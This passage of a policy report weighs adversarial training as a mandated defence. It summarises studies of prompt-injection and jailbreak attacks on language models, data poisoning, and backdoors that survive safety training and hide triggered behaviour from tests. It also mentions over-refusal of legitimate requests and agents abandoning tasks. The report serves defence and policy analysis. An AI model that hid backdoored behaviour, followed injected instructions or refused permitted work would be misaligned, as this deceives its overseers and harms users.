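p₊ is the probability that the model would write that token if it had been shown the injection and told to ignore it, and p₋ is the probability if it had been told to obey it. Tokens that fit the user's task get a positive score, and tokens that fit the attacker's get a negative one. The developer can calculate these scores during training because they know where the injection is, but the finished agent has to work without that information.

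He and colleagues then attacked the trained agents with two programs that kept rewriting each injection for up to about 250 attempts. The table shows the results for the more successful program and the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Model | Defence | Attacked tasks where the attacker succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 17.5% | 40.2% |
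| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD, an earlier training method | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's training to rank instructions | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The same, plus PIPETTE | 10.0% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE gave the best protection on all three models and hardly changed their performance on ordinary tasks. Qwen3-4B, which He and colleagues did not include in this comparison, improved slightly, from completing 61.9% of ordinary tasks to 64.9%. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task between 87.5% and 90% of the time with PIPETTE, down from 97.5% without it, although without PIPETTE it often carried out the attacker's task as well.

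The training used tasks from one benchmark and the tests used another, so the agents learned something general. But the attackers ran on a model with only four billion parameters and used standard prompts not adapted to how PIPETTE works, and the tests covered only 40 tasks. He and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with a larger budget might succeed more often. They also haven't checked the strategy scores against human judgement, or shown that repetition was the only reason PISmith's collection did worse. The agents trained for a single round, and nobody has yet looked for weaknesses that the training introduced.

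### Jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

Most of the evidence so far concerns prompt injection. For jailbreaks, the largest recent test of leading models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026). Franco tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to malware. The attackers were open models with their safety training removed, and they could see only the text the Anthropic models returned. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, agreed that the answer was harmful.

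| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that rewrites the request in response to refusals | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| The same search, counting only attempts the model answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises once worked well but now almost never do. Attacks that adapt still succeed often enough to matter, mostly within the first one or two rewrites. In total, the five judges confirmed 1,315 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5.

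When Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 returned an answer, the search succeeded at almost the same rate against both. Fable 5 appears much safer in the first row mainly because it answered less often. Counting the persuasive rewordings as well, it returned an answer to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's advantage against persuasion remained when Franco counted only the answered requests.

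That advantage disappeared in the next version. A single persuasive rewording succeeded about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Over the same period, the search became about half as successful on requests involving harm to children. Part of the overall increase may be because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1. But a new version can become stronger in one area and weaker in another, so a developer can't assume it keeps all the protection of the old one.

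The study provides little evidence about the effect of adversarial training itself, because Franco compared finished products and Anthropic changes many things from one model to the next. The tests also excluded the filters and monitoring that surround the models in normal use. The results do reflect the combined effect of a leading developer's safety work on the models, which resisted known tricks well and partly resisted an attacker who responded to refusals.

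### How both sets of results can be true

Two of these studies tested Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo tasks, with very different results. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat it 96% of the time, while the most successful attack by He and colleagues beat it 12.5% of the time. He and colleagues took their search method from Nasr and colleagues.

The attackers' resources explain some of the difference. He and colleagues used a small attacking model and stopped after 248 attempts. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large resources to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. The choice of target model also matters. He and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and the same attack succeeded against that model only 17.5% of the time when it had no defence. The model completed just 40% of its ordinary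 tasks, so it probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks as well.

Developers' budgets also vary enormously. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a powerful AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many requests. That figure excludes the computing used to train GPT-Red. The university teams behind StruQ and similar defences could not have done anything comparable. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about what OpenAI can achieve, and a small company could not necessarily repeat OpenAI's success.

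The studies also count success differently. OpenAI's figure of under 4% is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any attack worked, and Dziemian counted a model as broken if even one of thousands of attacks succeeded. A model with a low failure rate per attempt can still be broken by an attacker who can keep trying.

Together, the results suggest that training against a strong and varied attacker makes a language model much harder to fool, including in new situations. They don't show that the model can stop a skilled attacker who has time to adapt. For prompt injection, the most useful next test would be to give independent experts a large budget and let them adapt their attacks to a model trained as GPT-5.6 was.

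Nasr and colleagues broke StruQ and Meta SecAlign, yet both defences could have met a legal requirement to "train on adversarial examples". To bring the benefits that OpenAI reports, a rule would also have to cover how strong and varied the training attacks are, and whether the developer keeps looking for new ones as the model changes.

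## Poisoned data, hidden backdoors, privacy and model theft

The attacks in the last two sections reach a finished model through its inputs. Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from, work out whose records are in that data, or copy the model. Some security frameworks recommend adversarial training against other attacks as well as evasion. HITRUST, for example, also offers it as a possible measure against poisoning.

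### Why poisoning is a different problem

The min-max procedure assumes that the training examples are sound, but a poisoning attack corrupts them before training begins. If someone has mislabeled a picture, adversarial training teaches the model to give that wrong label even when the picture changes slightly.

Some poisoning attacks are meant to make a model misjudge one particular input, such as a photograph of a certain face. The attacker slightly alters some training pictures, often leaving their labels correct, so that a model trained on them gets the chosen photograph wrong. The attacker doesn't alter the photograph itself, so it contains no change for a robust model to resist.

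Other poisons are meant to ruin the model's overall accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training can help against these, because a model that has learned to ignore small changes to pictures may also ignore a poison made of small changes. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) cites earlier work in which models trained this way on poisoned data did nearly as well as models trained on clean data. But in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), which tested a more damaging poison, adversarial training improved accuracy without fully restoring it. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) presents poisons that make adversarial training ineffective. A developer can notice this kind of attack before release, because the model does badly on ordinary tests.

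### Training against simulated poisons

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, adapted adversarial training to attacks on the training data. For each small batch of training pictures, their program does the following:

1. Split the batch at random into "poisons" and "targets". In most of the experiments, about three quarters were poisons.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets.
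3. Alter the poisons slightly, so that learning from them would push the model towards giving the targets that wrong label.
4. Train the model on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their original labels.

This trains the model to get the targets right despite the poisons. The simulated attack is stronger than a real one because the developer can prepare poisons on the actual model at its current stage of training, whereas a real attacker has to use a substitute model.

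On CIFAR-10, one poisoning attack succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended network and in none against a network trained this way. The attackers knew about the defence and had trained their substitute model with it. But there were only 20 trials, and 20 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

Geiping and colleagues also compared several defences against another attack, in a setting where the developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network:

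| Defence | Poisoning success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8/255 | 5% | 77.8% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% |
| A filter that removes suspicious pictures | 0% | 92.1% |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped this attack, but it reduced accuracy much more than training on simulated poisons did. The filter did best, but the researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned pictures to look for, which a real developer would not know. When they trained networks from scratch against the attack in the previous paragraph, training on simulated poisons protected the networks much better than filters did.

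To defend against backdoors, the developer also has to guess what the trigger might look like. A small logo used as a trigger worked 79.7% of the time against an undefended network. Training with patches of random noise reduced this only to 66.1%, while patches cut from other photographs reduced it to 25.6%.

### When robustness makes a backdoor easier to plant

Adversarial training can also help an attacker who has access to the training data. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) added a small patch to the corner of some training pictures from one class and left the labels correct. They trained one network normally and another with PGD, then measured how often each network assigned other pictures with the patch to that class.

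On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked 17.2% of the time against the ordinary network and 67.2% against the adversarially trained one. The rates were 64.1% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and 3.9% and 65.4% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a fifth as many poisoned pictures on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still worked 88.9% of the time against the adversarially trained network, compared with 15.2% against the ordinary one.

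Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each network uses. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people cannot see and an attacker can easily disturb. Adversarial training therefore makes the network depend more on visible features. The patch is one of those features, and in the poisoned data it always appears with the same label. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but one reviewer suggested in a published review that the result be presented as this narrower claim about correctly labelled triggers instead of as a general trade-off.

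The order of the defences matters too. Two methods that search the training data for poisoned pictures found only about half of them when the network was adversarially trained. They had found 82% and 100% in an ordinary network, but in that test the pictures were mislabelled as well as poisoned, so adversarial training may not explain the whole drop. A method that cleans the network after training reduced the backdoor's success rate on the robust ImageNet network from 65.4% to 1.1%.

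Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the earlier finding is incomplete because the effect depends on which changes the developer trains against. When training allowed each pixel to change by up to 12/255, a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10 still worked every time. At 16/255 it almost never worked, but clean accuracy fell to about 70%. Training against small shifts in pixel positions reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3.0%, with clean accuracy of 84.2%. Shifting the pixels probably distorts the patch, so the network never learns to rely on it.

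Those shifts did little against a different trigger, a faint image blended over the whole picture, but ordinary per-pixel training cut that backdoor's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Across seven backdoors, the combination lowered the average success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, one backdoor still worked 22.9% of the time. In the more cautious journal version, they conclude that common forms of adversarial training work only against certain triggers.

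Adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to backdoors, but it does not always do so. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites five studies of the relationship and summarises their general observation that models robust to certain attacks "may become more vulnerable" to backdoors. A developer who trains only against small pixel changes, the usual choice, should expect some added risk from backdoor patches in the training data.

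### Clean data can strengthen a poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting poisoned data with clean data can make the poison more effective rather than less. In their simplest experiment, they put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". They then trained a small network on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network mistook 9.8% of new patched pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

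A simple calculation illustrates their explanation. Suppose the model can link the odd behaviour partly to the task, with weight a, and partly to the trigger, with weight b. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model learns only that a + b = 1 and can put most of the weight on a. The clean examples have the same task without the trigger or the behaviour, so a must be 0. That leaves b = 1, and the trigger works on its own, even in an unrelated task.

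Adding clean training data also strengthened backdoors in language models. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. In another test, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to prompts containing a trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

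Clarke and colleagues didn't test adversarial training, but their result suggests that any defence that judges suspicious data in isolation could miss poisons. A developer who tests simulated poisons on a language model would need to include the clean data that will surround them in real training, because the poisons may look harmless without it.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

The best-known evidence on backdoors in language models comes from the 2024 study "Sleeper Agents", in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to remove them. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it hid the behaviour better and appeared safe in tests.

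A likely reason is that the developer doesn't know the trigger. The search finds other prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and training on them teaches the model not to misbehave on those prompts. The real trigger never appears in the training, so the model isn't taught to stop responding to it.

Later results vary with the model and the training method. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication on Meta's Llama models, tested other kinds of training. Training on helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one large model but failed on others. A second kind of training often worked where the first had failed, though it seemed only to suppress the backdoor. Neither method worked on one of the smaller models.

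Attacking the model's internals has worked better than searching for prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training on models with backdoors that made them give harmful answers when a prompt contained certain keywords. The developer didn't know the keywords and had only a rough idea of the bad behaviour. The method greatly weakened the backdoor in every case they tested, with no substantial evidence of harm to ordinary performance.

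*BEEAR* (2024) applies a similar method to embeddings, a model's internal numerical representations. It relies on the observation that different triggers shift these embeddings in roughly the same direction, so a developer can search for that shift without knowing the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also relies on this kind of similarity. The developer plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to weaken any unknown backdoor as well.

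These methods work best when the developer can guess the hidden behaviour. A developer who trains against harmful answers may miss a backdoor that inserts a secret key into computer code. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, included this kind of backdoor in tests on two small models. After further training on clean examples, the backdoors still worked 69% of the time on one model and 65% on the other, averaged over six attacks. Their method, which edits the model's parameters directly, reduced these rates to 2% and 5%, but only because they already knew the trigger.

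### Why a robust model can reveal its training data

A model usually does better on examples from its training set than on new ones. In an attack called membership inference, an attacker uses this difference to guess whether a particular person's record was in the set. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) found that adversarial training makes the difference larger.

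The developer wants the model to be stable around every possible input, but can train it to be stable only around the training examples. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for instance, labelled 96% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 47% of attacked test pictures.

Song and colleagues designed an attack to exploit this gap. They altered each picture with PGD and checked how confident the network was in the correct label. If the confidence stayed above a chosen level, they guessed that the picture came from the training set. They also tried the usual version, which leaves the picture unaltered. The table gives the share of correct guesses for whichever version did better in each case. Random guessing would score 50%.

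| Pictures | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (Yale Face) | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% |

To compare these results with chance, they calculated the attacker's advantage:

advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses − 0.5)

The attacker's score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the score from 0.15 to 0.51, a factor of about 3.5. The largest increase among all six defences tested was a factor of 4.5, on the pictures of faces.

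The size of the leak depends on the training method. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with TRADES was almost exactly as robust as the one trained with PGD, but the attacker guessed correctly only 67.1% of the time. More training data should also reduce the leak. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, cites a proof of this.

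The figures in the table don't directly measure the risk to a real person. Song and colleagues chose the confidence level that worked best, which an attacker would have to estimate, and half of their test pictures came from the training set. Suppose instead that only one in 100 of the people an attacker checks is in a hospital's training data, and that the attacker guesses correctly 75% of the time for members and non-members alike. Only about 3% of the people the attacker picks out would be members, which is three times the rate from picking people at random.

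Duddu and colleagues report that adversarial training also makes it easier to reconstruct training data. Raff and colleagues recommend differential privacy as a defence against this kind of leak, but it can make a model easier to evade. One study in the survey found that the right settings can avoid this. A developer who needs both robustness and privacy therefore has to test the two defences together.

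### Model theft

There is little evidence on whether adversarial training makes a model easier or harder to copy. *Careful What You Wish For* (2022) described the answer as unknown at the time and set up a direct comparison. An attacker sends the same public pictures to an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one, then trains a copy of each on its answers.

Duddu and colleagues cite one study that found robust models easier to steal but did not explain why. They suggest that a robust model gives similar answers to similar inputs, so a thief needs fewer queries to work out how it behaves.

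Robustness has mixed effects on proving ownership of a stolen model. Some owners identify stolen copies by checking whether the same adversarial examples fool both models, and the survey reports that this works less well when the original is robust. But adversarial training can make it harder to claim falsely that an independent model is a copy of one's own.

### What a general rule would require

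The table brings these results together with those on evasion, jailbreaks and prompt injection from the previous two sections.

| Attack | Effect of adversarial training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Helps against the kinds of attack used in training, and less against others | Strong for images; mixed for malware and Go |
| Jailbreaks | Helps, but attackers who adapt still get through | Moderate |
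| Prompt injection | Helps most when the training attacks are strong and varied | Moderate; the best results come from a developer's own tests |
| Poisoning that ruins general accuracy | Helps against small changes, but some poisons defeat it | Moderate, for images |
| Poisoning aimed at one input | Helps; simulated poisons cost less accuracy than the ordinary method | Limited to small image tests |
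| Backdoors in image classifiers | Can help or harm, depending on the trigger and the training | Fairly strong for both effects |
| Backdoors in language models | Training on prompts can hide them; training on internal changes can weaken them | Limited to a few studies |
| Membership inference | Harms | Strong for image classifiers |
| Reconstruction of training data | Harms | Moderate |
| Copying a model through queries | May harm | Weak |
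| Stealing the parameters in a break-in | None | Follows from how the method works |

A law that required adversarial training as general protection would make some systems less secure. A hospital that complied could make its scan reader harder to fool but also make it easier for an outsider to find out who its patients are. A company that trains a model on pictures from the open internet could make it resistant to faint pixel changes but more likely to learn a planted trigger.

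The rule would do less damage if it named the attack the training is meant to stop. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act already lists poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks separately, so a regulator could ask for evidence on each. Developers who use adversarial training could then be required to check for the side effects that matter in their case. The hospital would run a membership-inference test on the finished model. The company using pictures from the internet would look for backdoors both before and after adversarial training, since the clean-up that worked best in Weng and colleagues' experiments was applied to the trained network.

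## What it costs in computing, accuracy and usefulness

Adversarial training requires extra computing power, which developers can budget for. It also causes models to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and refuse some reasonable requests, and these problems mostly affect users.

### Why training takes longer

In ordinary training, a program runs the network forwards on a batch of pictures to calculate the loss, then backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. Each step of a PGD attack needs another run forwards and backwards, this time to calculate how each pixel should change. A K-step attack therefore adds K of these runs to the one that ordinary training needs:

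cost of adversarial training ≈ (K + 1) × cost of ordinary training

Mądry and colleagues used a seven-step attack on CIFAR-10, which multiplies the computation needed for training by about eight, and a 40-step attack on handwritten digits, which multiplies it by about 41. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, about seven times as long. They estimated that adversarial training usually takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

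*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* gives a much higher figure, from 100 to over 1,000 times, citing Mądry and colleagues. The number of attack steps can't explain this, because even 100 times would need 99 steps for every update. Larger networks and repeated trial runs could explain some of the difference.

Comparing an old adversarial training program with a modern ordinary one would also produce a ratio in the hundreds, but this would overstate the extra time adversarial training needs, because the same improvements speed up both kinds of training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training program at 4,966 minutes, whereas modern programs can train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in minutes. With the modern improvements, adversarial training with a seven-step attack reached similar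 robustness in 17 minutes.

A factor of about eight is therefore a better estimate for the seven-step method. If a mandate required this method for a model that normally costs $100,000 to train, training would cost about $800,000 at a factor of eight and $100 million at a factor of 1,000.

### Free and fast versions

Shafahi and colleagues introduced "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to improve both the network and the attack. The pass already calculates how to change the parameters, and extending it by one layer also calculates how to change the pixels.

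Each run advances the attack by only one step, so the program trains on the same batch m times in a row. It makes fewer passes through the whole training set to keep the total computation about the same as for ordinary training. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Training method | Time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
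| Ordinary | 780 | 95.0% | 0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 5,418 | 87.3% | 45.5% |
| Free, m = 2 | 816 | 91.5% | 33.4% |
| Free, m = 8 | 785 | 86.0% | 46.3% |

Free training that repeated each batch eight times (m = 8) matched the robustness of seven-step PGD training in about a seventh of the time. Increasing m eventually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, possibly because the network loses what it learned from earlier batches while it repeats the current one.

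Wong and colleagues returned to the one-step FGSM attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found unreliable for training, but started it from a random point within the budget instead of the original picture. This "fast" training needs one run for the attack and one for the update, so each pass through the training set takes twice as much computation as usual. In their timings, a pass took 13 seconds with free training, 25 seconds with fast training and 105 seconds with a seven-step attack, almost exactly matching the formula's ratios of 1, 2 and 8.

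With a better training schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, fast training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes on one graphics card. On ImageNet, with a smaller perturbation budget of 2/255, it reached 43% in 12 hours on four cards. Free training took 52 hours to reach the same level, but its clean accuracy was higher (64.4% versus 60.9%).

Fast training can also fail completely. Wong and colleagues describe "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. When they increased the attack step size from 10/255 to 16/255 in one experiment, robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to 0%. Clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 86.1%, so a developer who ran only ordinary tests would have chosen the network with no robustness to PGD.

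In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to training with attacks that are always the same size. The network learns to handle the exact changes used in training, but not smaller ones. One network trained with changes of 8/255 did much worse against changes of 2/255 than against some larger ones.

A developer can watch for the collapse by running PGD on a few training pictures and stopping training when accuracy drops. In the experiment with the larger step, this produced a network with 40.4% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 70.9%. Teymourian and colleagues' own method, SORA, instead adjusts the step size during training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it reached 35.5% robust accuracy, while two earlier fast methods stayed below 2%.

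They also searched for better settings for the earlier methods, but found none that worked well on both the medical images and standard datasets. Published training times don't include the time spent on such a search. Published comparisons are also unreliable because they use different networks, training schedules and extra data, which is why *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) tests more than 20 fast methods under identical conditions. A small company can afford fast adversarial training, but a recipe that worked on CIFAR-10 may give no protection on the company's own data.

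### What language models need

Developers usually apply adversarial training to a language model after its main training, so it multiplies the computing needed for only this later, much smaller stage. But each attack can take a lot of work. Fu and Wang point out that finding a jailbreak in text requires either a difficult search or rewriting by people or AI agents. Attacks on embeddings avoid most of that work.

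OpenAI used far more computing to train GPT-Red, its attacking model. According to OpenAI's announcement, the training was on the scale of some of the company's largest post-training runs (post-training follows a model's initial training on text). Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI can spread the cost over several generations of models and a very large number of users.

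Model size affects how much computing both attack and defence need. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The tasks included detecting spam and judging film reviews. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attack texts, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

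Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, using little computing power compared with the original training. On the spam task, adversarial training with just 0.001% of the original training's computing cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that the total was higher.

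Howe and colleagues then asked how much an attacker has to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the developer spends more. For a model of a given size, their results roughly follow

attack computing ∝ (defence computing)ˢ, with s below 1

If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. However, larger models take more compute to attack for the same amount of defence compute. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it.

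The formula compares how the two costs grow, not their totals. The developer pays for training once, while an attacker who uses this method must run a new search for every message. One spam message earns very little, so a modest rise in the cost of each attack could be enough to deter spammers. It would matter less to an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a bank.

The results also depend on the attack being similar to those used in training, which added text at the end of a message. Large models kept most of their protection when the attacker inserted the text slightly earlier, but no model was reliably protected when it came at the beginning. More training against one kind of attack may therefore do little to protect against another.

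### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that for some tasks no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Their example task has one strong clue to the label, which is right 95% of the time, and thousands of weak clues, which together are right more than 99% of the time. The attacker can make the weak clues point to the opposite label but can't flip the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh used a similar task in a later proof.

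Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on unattacked inputs:

1. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of unattacked inputs, and then it disagrees with the weak clues.
2. The classifier can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it must side with the weak clues in at least four-fifths of these disagreements.
3. Under attack, the strong clue is still right 95% of the time, but the weak clues now disagree with it and are wrong.
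4. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the ordinary ones, so it sides with the strong clue at most one-fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19%.

(In the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, every clue points to the wrong label.) In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p,

robust accuracy ≤ p / (1 − p) × (1 − clean accuracy)

A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 76%. One that uses only the strong clue has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. More training data doesn't remove the conflict, because the weak clues do improve accuracy on inputs that no one has attacked.

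Accuracy and robustness need not conflict on real pictures, which people seem to recognise both accurately and robustly. But the faint patterns that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore help it classify clean pictures. TRADES lets a developer choose how much of that information to give up, but doesn't remove the trade-off.

With few training examples, adversarial training can even improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on handwritten digits, where learning to ignore small changes helps a network trained on little data. As they added examples, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

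Robust accuracy may also require more training data than clean accuracy, a result Tsipras and colleagues credit to a 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues. The network has to learn the right answer for a whole region around each picture. Mądry and colleagues' network did far better on attacked training pictures than on attacked test pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 100 million artificial ones. A hospital with a few thousand labelled scans of a rare disease may have no good way to generate more.

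### How much accuracy the best models lose

The network that led RobustBench in April 2026 labels 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about one percentage point less than the leaderboard's ordinary network. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, training with seven-step PGD lowered accuracy on clean pictures by nearly eight points. The loss on clean pictures has therefore become much smaller, though the ordinary network is a baseline, not the most accurate one available. The leading robust network is still 20 points less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones.

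Adversarial training can reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Shafahi and colleagues' ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 78.8%. Training with seven-step PGD lowered this to 59.9%, and the network labelled only 22.5% of attacked pictures correctly. Free training with m = 8 did better on both measures, with 62.1% and 25.6%.

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites research showing that adversarial training can also create severe differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data, which an average can hide. A model that reads medical scans might lose two percentage points of accuracy overall but far more on one disease, and a buyer would see this only if the developer reported each disease separately.

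### Refusals and unfinished tasks

For a chatbot, the corresponding problem is refusing legitimate requests, as when the R2D2 model refused to tell a story. For an agent, it is abandoning a task because something in an email or web page looks suspicious. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose or a programmer who asks about a security flaw is more likely to be refused than someone who asks for a recipe.

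How much adversarial training reduces performance on ordinary tasks depends heavily on the method. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3.6-27B, the older SecOPD training lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed by about nine percentage points, and PIPETTE lowered it by only one. Howe and colleagues' classifiers usually kept their accuracy on ordinary text or improved it.

OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 lost no ordinary capability is plausible, since training rewarded the defending models for finishing their tasks. But the announcement gives no figures for refusals or capabilities, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how the protection affected the model's usefulness.

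### When the protection is worth the cost

The break-even rule from Raff and colleagues assumes that a robust model gets attacked inputs wrong only as often as other inputs. In measured results, it gets them wrong more often. The following extension, which is not in their paper, replaces the assumption with the model's robust accuracy, R. As before, z is the loss of clean accuracy and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. r is the cost of an error caused by an attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error.

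If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model prevents a share p × R of costly errors and adds a share (1 − p) × z of ordinary ones. It is the better choice if

p > z / (z + r × R)

Suppose adversarial training lowers a model's accuracy on clean inputs by 5 percentage points but raises its accuracy on attacked inputs from zero to 70%. If all errors are equally harmful, the training reduces total harm once attacks exceed 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7% of inputs. At that rate, 667 of every 10,000 inputs would be attacks, and the trained model would stop 467 of them but make 467 extra mistakes on the rest. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.07%, or seven attacks in 10,000 inputs.

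The table applies the formula to measured results. For the agents, an unfinished task counts as an ordinary error, and R is the reduction in the attack success rate, because some attacks fail even without the defence.

| Robust model | Loss on ordinary inputs (points) | Attacks prevented | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD | 7.8 | 45.5% | 14.6% | 0.17% |
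| CIFAR-10, leader in April 2026 | 1.1 | 73.7% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| CIFAR-100, seven-step PGD | 19.0 | 22.5% | 46% | 0.84% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent, SecOPD | 9.3 | 40% | 19% | 0.23% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent, PIPETTE | 1.0 | 65% | 1.5% | 0.015% |

The best methods lower the threshold about tenfold or more, so arguments against a mandate may be out of date if they rely on older accuracy losses. But every figure in the table assumes that real attackers use the kind of attack tested. When Tramèr and Boneh gave the attacker a second kind of change, robust accuracy fell to 16.4%. If it fell that low in the example above, the equal-cost threshold would rise from 6.7% to about 23%.

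Training costs also matter, especially for a model with few users. Raff and colleagues add a term for them and point out that if the robust model's extra errors on ordinary inputs outweigh the attacks it stops, there is no saving to justify the expense.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary training costs $10,000, an ordinary error costs $1, an error caused by an attack costs $100, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. With the same 5-point loss in ordinary accuracy and 70% robust accuracy, adversarial training would prevent $70,000 in attack losses per million inputs and add about $50,000 in ordinary errors, a net benefit of about $20,000. Fast training, at twice the ordinary cost, would pay for itself after half a million inputs. Training at eight times the ordinary cost would need 3.5 million inputs, and training at 1,000 times the ordinary cost would need about 500 million.

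### Who would pay under a mandate

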